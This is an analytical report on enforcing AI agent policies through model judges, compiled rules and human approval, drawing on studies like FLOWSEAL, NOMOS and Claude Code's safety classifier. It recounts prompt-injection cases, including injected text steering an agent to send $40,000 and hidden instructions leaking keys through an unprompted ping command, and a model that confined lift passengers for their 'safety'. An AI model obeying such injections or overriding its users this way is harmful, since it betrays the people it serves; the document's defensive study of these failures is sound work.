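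Anthropic responds to this problem by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out tool results and the agent's explanations. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't persuade it that a deletion is safe. But the classifier also has less evidence. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. PolicyGuard's judge could check the lookup, but only because it reads tool results, where an attacker can plant text.

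### Five readers of one rule

Even when the text is honest, the judge must decide what the rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which GPT-4 was told to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

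To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. They asked five open-weight models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and fair treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, the share exceeded 85%. The researchers measured the size of each split by its entropy:

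```
D  =  − Σ  P(y) · log₂ P(y)
```

P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. If all five agree, D is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. A rule requiring the response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five rules with the highest average D, and of those it is the closest to "be careful with customer data". Today's strongest models may agree more often than these five judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, but agreement alone wouldn't show that their verdicts matched what the company meant.

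Courts have the same difficulty and use conventions of interpretation to limit it. When He and colleagues gave all five models the same convention, such as reading the rule narrowly, disagreement usually fell, though the effect varied from rule to rule. Redrafting helped too. When a rule to "respect everyone's privacy", among other rights, became a rule not to "infringe upon anyone's privacy", average disagreement among 12 ways of reading it, all applied by one model, dropped from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the people who compared the two versions found no substantial change of meaning, but a ban on infringing privacy arguably requires less than a duty to respect it. Before deployment, a company could give a draft rule to several models and rewrite it wherever they disagree.

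He and colleagues add that the value of a broad standard depends on the institutions around it. Judges write down their reasons, follow precedent and answer to courts of appeal. A model that trains or polices another model usually has no such checks, though Google's engine logs each verdict with a rationale, so a company could at least review the verdicts.

Defenders of the model judge can answer the charge of inconsistency with a point from Kang and colleagues: compiling a policy also requires someone, often a model, to interpret it, and that interpretation can be wrong too, as with the $500 refund limit. But a compiled policy is interpreted only once, where people can inspect the interpretation, and every customer gets the same one. A model judge interprets the policy again in each case, so it can correct an earlier misreading but can also depart from a correct reading.

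### Asking the judge less

A company can keep the judge and give it less to decide. Shim and colleagues do this in FLOWSEAL, a defence for assistants that hold private records. Each record enters a store with its owner and a list of the people who may receive it. Ordinary code then decides whether a question for the judge arises at all. With the support agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads record 4417. The code compares the tool's output with the store and notes that a protected record is now involved.
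2. The agent writes an email to a courier firm. The code intercepts it and looks up the recipient. It would send the message at once to a trusted recipient and stop it for a blocked one, but the courier is neither.
3. The code gives the judge the record and the draft, without the conversation. The judge has to decide whether the draft reveals anything from the record.
4. The judge answers SAFE or BLOCKED, with no explanation that could itself leak something.

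A draft asking the courier to collect a parcel at noon should pass, although taint tracking alone would have blocked it, just as it marked "Thank you for your letter" confidential. A draft that mentions the customer's late payments should fail, even if the wording is new. A story elsewhere in the conversation about an urgent audit has no effect because the judge never reads it, but an attacker may still influence the draft's wording.

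Shim and colleagues measured what each part contributes by replacing or removing it:

| Version of FLOWSEAL | Sensitive items leaked in one of the new attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Judge replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Judge replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Interception switched off | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The zero is partly due to the test, in which every recipient was unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for consent. Still, the code needed the judge to tell harmless messages from leaks, and the judge helped little unless the code made it check every message. The complete system's leak rate ranged from 0% to 3.3% across the attacks tested. Its remaining errors came mainly from paraphrases that the judge missed, and it also blocked some messages that named a record without revealing its contents. The tests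 assumed trustworthy tools and excluded prompt injection.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction by having software give its classifier recorded facts. When a command would send code to a repository, the classifier's input now includes whether that repository is public, since that can determine whether the command is routine or a leak. After this and related changes, the classifier missed 7% of artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12%. Anthropic also added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has asked.

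The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on how the judge's answer combines with the other checks:

```
as a veto:      run the call if   checks(call)  AND  judge(call)
as a release:   run the call if   checks(call)  OR   judge(call)
```

Google's engine acts as a veto on top of ordinary access controls, so a mistaken approval lets through only what the agent already had permission to do. FLOWSEAL's judge acts as a release, because a SAFE verdict sends a message that the labels alone would have stopped. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge wrongly answers SAFE, provided every outgoing message passes through the interceptor and the code tracks the records correctly. A veto suits actions for which the company can already write an acceptable outer limit on what the agent may do, while a release makes sense when the labels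 would otherwise stop most useful work, as happens with over-tainting.

Neither arrangement lets the judge consent on the owner's behalf. In a further test, the record owners were willing to share their records if the assistant asked. With FLOWSEAL, the assistant delivered only 32.7% of the records it could have shared, compared with 61% to 86% under the four prompt-based or filtering defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the assistant asking for consent less often.

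## The case for sending the decision to a person

A model judge can estimate whether a customer would agree to share a record, but only the customer can consent. People who favor sending decisions to a person point to conditions like this one, which depend on a person's decision. Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline because they were in the hospital. The agent can look up the deadline and perhaps confirm the hospital stay. But someone with authority over refunds has to decide whether to make an exception, and until they do, there is no answer for the agent or a model judge to find.

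Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as a typical business rule. Software can enforce it without assessing whether a refund is deserved, because the rule requires only an authorised person's approval. Declassification works the same way, and so does a rule that disclosures must be necessary, provided the company names someone to decide which ones are.

### Settling the facts and returning the rest

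*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) formalises this division of labour for privacy law. It divides a rule's conditions into objective predicates, which software can decide from records, and subjective predicates, which need human input. Each condition is true, false or unknown in the log, and subjective ones stay unknown until a person answers. The paper's algorithm, reduce, replaces every known condition with its value and returns what is left, called the residual policy.

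Suppose a company lets its agent send customer data to an outside firm only if the firm is under contract and the disclosure is necessary to resolve a complaint. The first condition is objective and the second subjective:

```
allowed(m)  =  contracted(recipient of m)  ∧  necessary(m)
```

The log contains two messages. The agent sent m1 to a courier under contract and m2 to a marketing firm without one.

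```
m1:   true  ∧ necessary(m1)   →   necessary(m1)
m2:   false ∧ necessary(m2)   →   false
```

The second message broke the rule whether or not it was necessary, so the auditor only has to decide whether the courier needed the data in m1.

An "or" in a rule can also save the auditor work. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a hospital may send a patient's health information to the patient's doctor for treatment, or to anyone if the patient has consented to that transmission. Whether a purpose counts as treatment is subjective, but the auditor doesn't have to decide if the log contains the patient's consent.

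Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual policy contains only conditions the log leaves unknown, and that the residual policy always agrees with the original, however much information the log later gains. An auditor can therefore work in rounds. In their second example, a records office must answer a request as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and Bob from the records office replies on day 11. The algorithm confirms Bob's role and the deadline, but leaves three questions open: whether Bob's message contains the record, whether the office could have answered on day 3, and whether it could have answered on day 7, the other time in the log before the reply.

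The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), tested the method on simulated hospital logs and found it fast enough for practical use. Garg and colleagues estimated that software could fully settle only 17 of the 84 disclosure clauses in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so people would still have to decide at least part of the other 67.

Some of that work no longer needs a person. Garg and colleagues classed "does the message contain the record?" as subjective because messages may be in ordinary language, but a language model can now answer that question, with some errors. Other subjective conditions depend on a particular party's judgement. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital give information to the police if the hospital believes a death was suspicious. A model could read the file and predict what the hospital would believe, but the prediction doesn't satisfy the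 condition unless the hospital has delegated that judgement to the model.

Software can sometimes partly answer even a question about someone's purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) models how a person pursuing a given purpose would behave and compares logged actions with that behaviour. Under a rule that allows information to be used only for medical treatment, an auditor can conclude that an action was a violation if doing nothing would have served treatment better. If the action is consistent with treatment, the auditor still has to judge whether treatment was the real reason for it.

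### An approval that software can check

After a person decides, the monitor needs a record of the decision that the agent can't stretch or forge. For the late refund, the condition could be:

```
approved(call)  =  there is an unused approval A such that
                   A.action = call.action   ∧   A.arguments = call.arguments
                   ∧   A.person has authority over this action
```

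The monitor marks approval A as used before the refund tool runs. An approval for a $150 refund to customer 4417 then can't be used for a $1,500 refund, another customer or a second refund.

The match has to be exact because a loose one lets an attacker's instruction pass as the user's. In the banking tests, *NOMOS* counted a payment as requested if its recipient already appeared in the account's history. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but injected text led the agent to send $40,000 to a known payee in four instalments. The monitor allowed all four. The developers say closing this gap would require tying each payment to a request for that payment.

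The approval must also arrive through a channel the model can't write to, such as the user's own messages in *NOMOS*. This is harder when one agent delegates to another. As Anthropic explains, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally go. Something the main agent made up can then look like the user's wish. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still be compared with the user's real messages. Even a genuine user message carries only that user's authority. A customer can confirm a change to their own booking but can't approve an exception on a manager's behalf.

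*NOMOS* makes each confirmation valid for one attempt. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and obtain an explicit "yes". In one run, the user confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently retried. *NOMOS* blocked the retry even though the user wanted the booking, and the agent handed the conversation to a human. The developers defend the rule by saying that an agent retrying on its own can drift away from what the user approved. Requiring the retry to match the confirmed call exactly would prevent that, but if a payment had gone through despite an error message, an identical retry would charge the user twice.

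The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the calls *NOMOS* blocked in the airline tests and 84% in the retail tests. The share of an agent's actions that break the rule depends on how much one "yes" covers. The unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes to airline bookings if every change needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced.

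The developers' compliance checker omits the duty to list the details because software can't check it. A harness can avoid the problem by building the confirmation message from the tool call, so the user sees the same amount and recipient that the tool will receive.

According to *TRACE* (2026), CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, by contrast expects an agent with 58 tools and 19 policies to resolve ambiguous requests itself where it can and ask the user only when necessary. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) notes that the policies also require confirmation before some actions, and that drivers have little attention to spare. An assistant that asked about every window and lamp would satisfy any confirmation rule but be too distracting to use on a motorway. The paper's system compiles the policy into rules and makes the agent correct any faults they reveal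 before its reply reaches the driver.

### People approve almost everything

The best recent evidence on how people handle frequent approval requests comes from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the tool's permission prompts. It says the figure was 97% by August. On its own, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

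Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

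The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so routine human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database might read more carefully. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

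Many users also reduce the number of prompts themselves. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random and a model graded the harm.

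### Fewer decisions, better described

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such failures as a reason to design around people's limits. Its "human weak link" principle covers users who misunderstand a prompt, administrators who grant too much access, and developers who introduce a bug into the monitor. The paper finds this weakness in two of the eleven real attacks it analyses.

Another of those attacks succeeded without anyone approving a bad request. Claude Code's developers had mistakenly exempted `ping`, a command that tests a network connection, from its approval prompts. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it gave `ping` to look up. The lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server without triggering a prompt, so even a more attentive user couldn't have stopped it.

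Supporters of human review reply that the problem is asking people hundreds of small questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole task before the agent starts. The rejections suggest that users read plans and are willing to say no. Some must concern taste or quality, though, so they don't show that users would notice an attack hidden in a plan.

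If the approval request for the late refund reads only "Allow process_refund?", the manager has almost nothing to judge. A useful request would include the amount, the missed deadline, the hospital stay and any evidence for it. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should fill in the amount and deadline from company records, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as a routine correction.

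Ordinary checks can also reduce the number of requests. Progent, for example, sends a person only the updates that widen the agent's permissions. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This catches an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but if the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action on the first attempt, no person reviews it.

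A person can also approve a general rule instead of deciding many cases separately. Bichhawat's *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* presents a method for inferring the most restrictive policy consistent with a log, which a person is then asked to validate. The auditor then has fewer entries to examine, and the company can enforce the policy on later actions. But a careless approval affects every case that fits the rule.

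### Before the act or after it

A blocking review holds an action until someone answers, while an audit lets the action run and examines the record later, when the auditor has more time and often more facts. Datta and colleagues (2011) developed audit methods because they found that access controls alone couldn't enforce privacy laws such as HIPAA. Garg and colleagues also designed their algorithm for audits. The algorithm can run as a live monitor only if the rule contains no subjective predicates and no duties that fall due later. With a subjective predicate, the monitor would have to wait for a person's judgment or assume an answer. Waiting for a person doesn't help with a later duty, because nobody can know on the day Alice makes her request whether the office will answer within 30 days.

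Audit works well when someone can undo the mistake. Claude Code's automatic mode can leave edits to project files for later review because version control keeps earlier versions. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm starts at 0, for actions such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

An audit can identify who received the leaked code, but it can't undo the leak. It also can't undo sending a medical record to a stranger, deleting a file with no backup, or paying a thief who has already withdrawn the money. These actions need a block or a decision before they happen. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its results on manual approval. A mistaken $20 credit to a known customer can wait for an audit, since the company can correct it on the next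 bill.

A company can give reviewers more time by delaying when an action becomes irreversible. The support agent could queue refunds for a manager to check each afternoon before any money leaves. The manager would more easily notice ten $150 refunds to the same account in one list than in ten separate prompts, but every customer would have to wait until the afternoon.

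## How much of a written policy can be compiled

The more of a policy code can enforce, the less is left to managers and model judges. In the most direct estimate, Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent policies. Their review of 80 benchmarks, described earlier, is less encouraging, since 61% stated no policy and another 24% stated only goals. The two results are consistent because two of the three policies came from the few benchmarks with verifiable rules, and the researchers had a model write such rules for the third.

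### Policies that nobody wrote down

When a benchmark states no policy, readers have to infer its designers' standard for safe behavior from the scoring. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent should refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in its instructions puts safety above obedience. Few people would dispute that, but the right standard for privacy is less clear. Under MobileSafetyBench, the agent should ask the user before sharing private information, while under MPCI it should judge for itself whether the setting is suitable.

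Hong and colleagues planned to reconstruct the missing policies from the scoring data but often couldn't. In CRMArenaPro, which tests agents on customer-relationship work, the correct response to one question about whether a sales lead was qualified was to refuse on privacy grounds, while an almost identical question was supposed to be answered. No single rule fits both cases, so they couldn't be compiled into a policy.

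All five benchmarks with verifiable rules tested agents built for one line of work, such as airline customer service. The designer of such an agent knows its tools and can go through them one by one. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents lacked verifiable rules.

### Six kinds of check

The second study examined three policies. τ²-bench (airline customer service) and CAR-bench (an in-car assistant) had policies written in ordinary language, and the researchers treated each sentence as a candidate requirement. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had no safety policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, and took 38 more from an automated hazard analysis.

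The researchers then set aside sentences that only gave information, requirements that no action by the agent could meet (such as a ban on storing personal data permanently), and rules that were impossible to follow with the available tools.

| Policy | Candidate statements | In scope | Enforceable by code | Share of those in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
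| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it, alone or in combination. For an airline agent, the checks work like this:

| Kind of check | What it does |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, confirms that the ticket belongs to this user |
| Schema constraint | Rejects any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user |
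| Temporal logic | Blocks every other tool until the user has authenticated |
| Information flow | Keeps other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Has fixed code, instead of the model, ask the user before a cancellation |
| Response template | Shows a prewritten summary after a cancellation, in place of the model's own wording |

API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in the airline policy, 65% in the car policy and 47% in the medical policy. Adding schema constraints, confirmations and templates raised the total covered by simple checks to 88 of 93, or 95%. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. A company can therefore enforce many of its handbook's rules without a system as elaborate as FORGE or Tether. Those systems mainly defend against leaks and injected text, which a customer-service handbook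 may not mention.

The requirements that resisted fell into four groups:

- **Style.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and offer no medical judgement of its own.
- **No fabrication.** The airline agent should give no information that didn't come from the user or a tool. Checking this means comparing every claim in a free-text reply with everything the agent has read.
- **Procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent should ask for the user's details before the details of the trip. Code can order tool calls, but these steps are questions in a conversation.
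- **Common sense.** The airline agent should not offer compensation unless the user "explicitly asks for it", and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

### What the 74% depends on

The choice of policies probably pushed the figure up. Hong and colleagues took two of the three policies from benchmarks they had already classed as verifiable, and they asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules when they generated the third. An ordinary company handbook is not selected or written this way. The GPT-5.2 policy had the lowest share, and without it the total would be 59 of 69, or 86%.

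The researchers also decided themselves what code could enforce, discussing borderline cases until they agreed. They call the result a conservative lower bound because a larger set of checks might enforce more. That reasoning is fair for the checks, but it doesn't correct for the choice of policies.

For the airline and car policies, the team built a check for every requirement it had called enforceable, and later ran these checks on working agents. For the medical policy, it built 23 of the 34. One more already existed in the benchmark, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A pharmacist could probably supply the missing information. If only working checks count, the total falls to 83 of 126, or 66%.

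Some working checks also rely on a fact supplied by the model. In the original airline benchmark, the tool that cancels a ticket takes only the ticket number. The guarded version also requires the agent to supply a user ID, which it compares with the ticket's owner. This catches an agent that has mixed up two customers. But if a caller lies about their identity and the agent believes them, the two IDs can still match.

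All three agents had a fixed set of tools, with 16 for the airline agent and eight for the medical assistant. This makes complete mediation easier. If the airline agent also had a web browser, it might cancel a booking through the public site, so the browser would need its own version of the rule on the cancellation tool.

### The same medical policy, compiled again

A second team, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), compiled the medical policy into Cedar in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rules. Cedar's tools then checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply, and another model compared the draft with the original text.

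The share of the policy that became rules varied by subject. Nine of the 12 points on writing to patient records produced rules, including a ban on backdating an entry without the user's permission, but only two of the seven points on privacy did. Four of the policy's eight parts produced no rules. They covered matters such as how the assistant presents itself and how it frames clinical reasoning.

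Mondl and colleagues left out five privacy points because checking each one would require a classifier to read the text. These points concern what the assistant writes or agrees to do. For example, it should summarise instead of pasting whole records, and it should not help anyone re-identify a patient.

The published rules draw on 17 of the policy's 56 points, or about 30%. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% that the first team called enforceable, because one point can contain several requirements and the first team also counted rules that it judged possible to enforce but hadn't built. The contrast between subjects is firmer evidence, because it comes from one team using one method on one document. Rules about fields in a record compiled well, but rules about what to write mostly didn't, and an instruction like "Be careful with customer data" contains both kinds.

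### Privacy as a set of permitted flows

Researchers were trying to turn privacy rules into logic long before AI agents existed. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) formalised contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the paper. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell an employer.

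A norm of this kind specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may pass. For the support agent, one norm might be:

```
sender:       support agent
recipient:    courier under contract
subject:      customer 4417
information:  delivery address
condition:    a delivery to this customer is booked
```

If the message contains the payment history instead of the address, the norm no longer permits it. An ordinary permission would specify the sender, the operation and the record, but not whom the data is about or where it is going.

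The condition can refer to earlier or later events. *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (2007) reproduces an example from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US law on financial privacy. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
IF    send(bank, third party, personal information)
THEN  previously  send(bank, consumer, notice)
  OR  eventually  send(bank, consumer, notice)
```

A monitor can find an earlier notice in its log, but it has to leave a later one to an audit.

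The slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* report that sample clauses from several US privacy laws fitted this form, and raise the question of whether a whole law would.

### What happened with HIPAA

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, answered that question for the parts of both laws that govern the transmission of information. The encoding runs to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. Its central definition is short:

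```
may send  =  (P1 or P2 or P3 ...)  and  (N1 and N2 and N3 ...)
```

Each P is a permitting clause, which allows a transmission if some condition holds, and each N is a restricting clause, which forbids one unless some condition holds. A lawful message must satisfy at least one permitting clause and every restricting clause. Cedar combines its rules in much the same way, requiring at least one permit and no forbid. HIPAA produced 58 permitting clauses, seven restricting clauses and 19 exceptions, so it prohibits any transmission it doesn't list. GLBA produced no permitting clauses, only five restricting clauses and ten exceptions, so it allows whatever it doesn't prohibit.

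The clause that lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment becomes four conditions:

```
the sender is acting as a covered entity, such as a hospital
the recipient is acting as a health-care provider for the patient
the information is protected health information
the purpose of the message is treatment by that provider
```

Software can check the first two against staff records. The third requires someone to read the message if it is free text, and the fourth depends on why the sender sent it. DeYoung and colleagues wrote such conditions into the logic as named placeholders for people to fill in. They did the same for beliefs, such as a hospital's suspicion that a death was due to a crime. A logician can therefore encode a clause completely even when software can't determine whether its conditions are met.

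The researchers left out a few sections that make abstract demands, such as GLBA's requirement that organisations develop standards "to ensure the security and confidentiality of customer records". That requirement is the closest equivalent in either law to "be careful with customer data".

They then estimated how much human checking each clause would need for every disclosure:

| Checking needed per disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
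|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 84 (20%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 of 84 (36%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 of 84 (44%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Even the first row requires some preparation. Almost every clause depends on what a message contains, so the researchers proposed deciding this in advance where possible. A bank's lawyers can approve the text of the annual privacy notice once, and every copy then counts as a valid notice. A hospital can give its information desk access only to directory information and have it answer only directory enquiries, so the purpose of everything the desk discloses is already known. Agent builders can use both methods by approving response templates in advance and giving agents a narrow set of tools.

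Using a language model instead of a person to judge the clauses in the second row would not change the share of clauses that code can decide.

The gap between HIPAA's 20% and the 74% for agent policies partly reflects a real difference between the policies. An airline's rules mostly concern dates, fares and ticket classes, which its database already stores, while HIPAA's mostly concern content, purpose and belief. The two teams also counted differently. Hong and colleagues treated a rule as enforceable if code could make the agent stop and ask the user, even though a person then decides every case. DeYoung and colleagues counted a clause as needing human effort whenever someone had to look at each disclosure. A hospital could make many HIPAA clauses count as enforceable by Hong and colleagues' standard if it added a box for staff to tick.

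Encoding a rule can also expose a fault in the original. GLBA lets a company that receives personal information from a bank pass it to an outsider only if the bank could lawfully have done so. Encoding this condition in logic showed that, read literally, it binds only a company that received the data directly from the bank. If that company lawfully passes the data to a second company, the second can pass it to a third without meeting the condition. DeYoung and colleagues regard this as a loophole and wrote a version of the clause that traces the data back to its origin.

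### Four ways of being vague

Someone has to deal with a sentence's vague words before it can be encoded. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, sorted the vague terms in 15 companies' website privacy policies into four kinds. The last column of the table below adds what a compiler would need for each kind.

| Kind | Examples | Share of vague terms | What a compiler would need |
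|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | as needed, appropriate, depending | 7% | A recorded event that triggers the rule, or a person who decides |
| Generalisation | generally, typically, mostly | 4% | A list of the exceptions |
| Modality | may, might, could | 71% | A choice between a permission, a duty and a ban |
| Numeric quantifier | some, certain, various | 19% | A number or a list |

The most common kind of vague wording is often the easiest to fix. In a policy for an agent, "may issue a credit" is a permission, and Cedar has a keyword for that. "Certain partners" has to be replaced with a list, which the company probably has. "As appropriate" is rarer, but it can't be resolved with a list.

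How vague a statement sounds to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to compile. In one study, people compared pairs of statements, and their answers were converted into scores, with higher scores for vaguer wording. A statement with only a word like "may" scored 2.9. Adding a generalisation, as in "we may generally collect", raised the score to 4.0. Adding a condition instead, as in "we may collect as necessary", lowered it to 1.9, presumably because a condition sounds like a limit. But the condition makes the statement harder to check in software, because the check then depends on a judgement about what is necessary, whereas "may collect" can be checked without any facts.

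Much of the vagueness comes from drafting habits. The researchers gave each policy an overall vagueness score, adjusted for length. Five large financial institutions that used a model form approved by US regulators scored between 0.35 and 0.96, while ten companies with no such requirements scored between 1.02 and 2.09. The sample is small, and banks may differ from shops and cable companies in other ways, but the two ranges don't overlap. The score covers only what a policy mentions, so the researchers had to record separately that two of the five institutions didn't state how long they keep data.

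### Eight readings of one instruction

"Be careful with customer data" has no vague quantifier or modal verb to repair. Its difficulty is that it stands for many narrower instructions, some of which a company could enforce today. Here are eight that the support agent's employer might have had in mind:

| What "careful" might mean | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open only the record of the customer whose case is open | Compile now | The ticketing system records which customer that is |
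| Verify a customer's identity before opening the record | Compile now | The log shows whether the identity check succeeded |
| Email a record only to the customer's address on file or to staff assigned to the case | Compile now | The company already holds both lists, and a taint can mark drafts based on the record |
| Fetch no more records than the job needs | Compile once someone sets a number | Code can count records but can't tell how many a job needs |
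| Keep sensitive details out of emails | Compile once someone lists the fields | Code can withhold a bank account number, but only after someone has called it sensitive |
| Don't hint to outsiders at what a record contains | Model judge | A paraphrase can reveal a debt without repeating a word of the file |
| Mention a bereavement or a debt with tact | Model judge | Tact depends on the wording and on what the customer has just written |
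| Give data to an outside firm only when the complaint can't be resolved without it | A person | The company has to decide how much privacy to give up for a quicker answer |

Some of these placements could change. If the company agreed that two kinds of dispute always justify sending the file to its outside auditor, code could handle those disputes and a manager would see only the rest. If it decided never to share data with outside firms, the last row would become a one-line ban. The list of sensitive fields can miss sensitive data, because a free-text note can contain anything, including a bank account number.

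The table also shows that the percentage of an instruction that is enforceable depends on how it is divided. The instruction is 0% enforceable when counted as one sentence. If it is split into these eight readings, 38% are enforceable now and 63% would be after someone supplied a number and a list. A different author might find six readings, or twelve, and get a different percentage.

### Stronger and weaker rewordings

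When a rule resists, its owner can replace it with a similar rule that code can check. A stronger rewording blocks everything the original forbids and some things it allows. A weaker one blocks only part of what the original forbids. If F is the set of actions that the original forbids and B is the set that the check blocks:

```
stronger:   F ⊆ B     (no breach gets through, some proper actions fail)
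weaker:     B ⊆ F     (no proper action fails, some breaches get through)
```

The airline policy in τ²-bench tells the agent, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with a weaker but more precise rule, which locks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A stronger option would be to give the agent no compensation tool and send every claim to staff. The versions differ in cases like these:

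| What happens | Rule as written | Exact word | No tool for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer replies "compensation" | Agent may offer it | Tool unlocks | Staff decide |
| The customer writes "I want something back for that delay" | Agent may probably offer it | Tool stays locked | Staff decide |
| The customer complains about a nine-hour wait and asks for nothing | Agent may not offer it | Tool stays locked | No payment |
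| The agent suggests replying "compensation", and the customer does | Breach | Tool unlocks | Staff decide |

The exact-word rule gives the airline a check that customers can't bypass with a hard-luck story, but the customer in the second row has to guess the required words. The rule is weaker in the last row and stricter in the second, so it meets neither definition above, and calling it "weaker" obscures the harm to honest customers. Matching more phrases would help them, but it would also unlock the tool for someone who wrote "I'm not asking for compensation".

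Taking the tool away guarantees that the agent never pays anyone who didn't ask, but staff then have to spend time on every claim, including the routine ones that the airline bought the agent to handle. It also doesn't enforce the whole policy sentence, because an agent with no tools could still make an offer by writing "you may be owed $200". Catching that would take a model judge that reads the draft.

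The Cedar version of the medical policy contains more of these trade-offs. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on queries for more than 50 records. Mondl and colleagues chose that limit because legitimate queries in the test data typically asked for ten or fewer. The rule allows a query for 40 records when the doctor needs only one, and blocks a query for 60 even if a long illness requires it. The original policy also requires the assistant to confirm with the user before making a duplicate entry. The test data contained no record of such confirmations, so the compiled rule forbids all duplicates. If a nurse gets the same reading twice in one session, the assistant therefore can't record the second one.

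Changing what the software records can avoid a bad trade-off. If the medical assistant's harness asked about the duplicate and logged the answer, the check could follow the original rule closely. Similarly, for the procedural rule about booking flights, Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the work between sub-agents, so that one collects the user's details before another asks about the trip. This enforces the order but requires rebuilding the agent, and it doesn't help a customer who gives all the information in the first message.

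### What would settle the share

The same count still needs to be done on policies that companies actually give their agents. Three policies are too few, especially when the share that can be compiled ranges from 60% to 94%. A few dozen handbooks from banks, hospitals, shops and software firms would show whether that share depends mainly on the industry, the subject of the rule or the drafting. Because policies differ so much, we would learn more from adding policies than from adding sentences from the same ones. The sample should include the unwritten rules that staff apply, because the first study suggests that these may be the larger part.

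The coders should have no stake in the result and should work separately, including when they divide the text into requirements. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy, while Hong and colleagues had 51 in scope. Coders should also sort each requirement into the four groups used above for "careful", because a yes-or-no label would put a rule that needs a missing list together with one that runs today. They should mark rules that work by asking a person separately.

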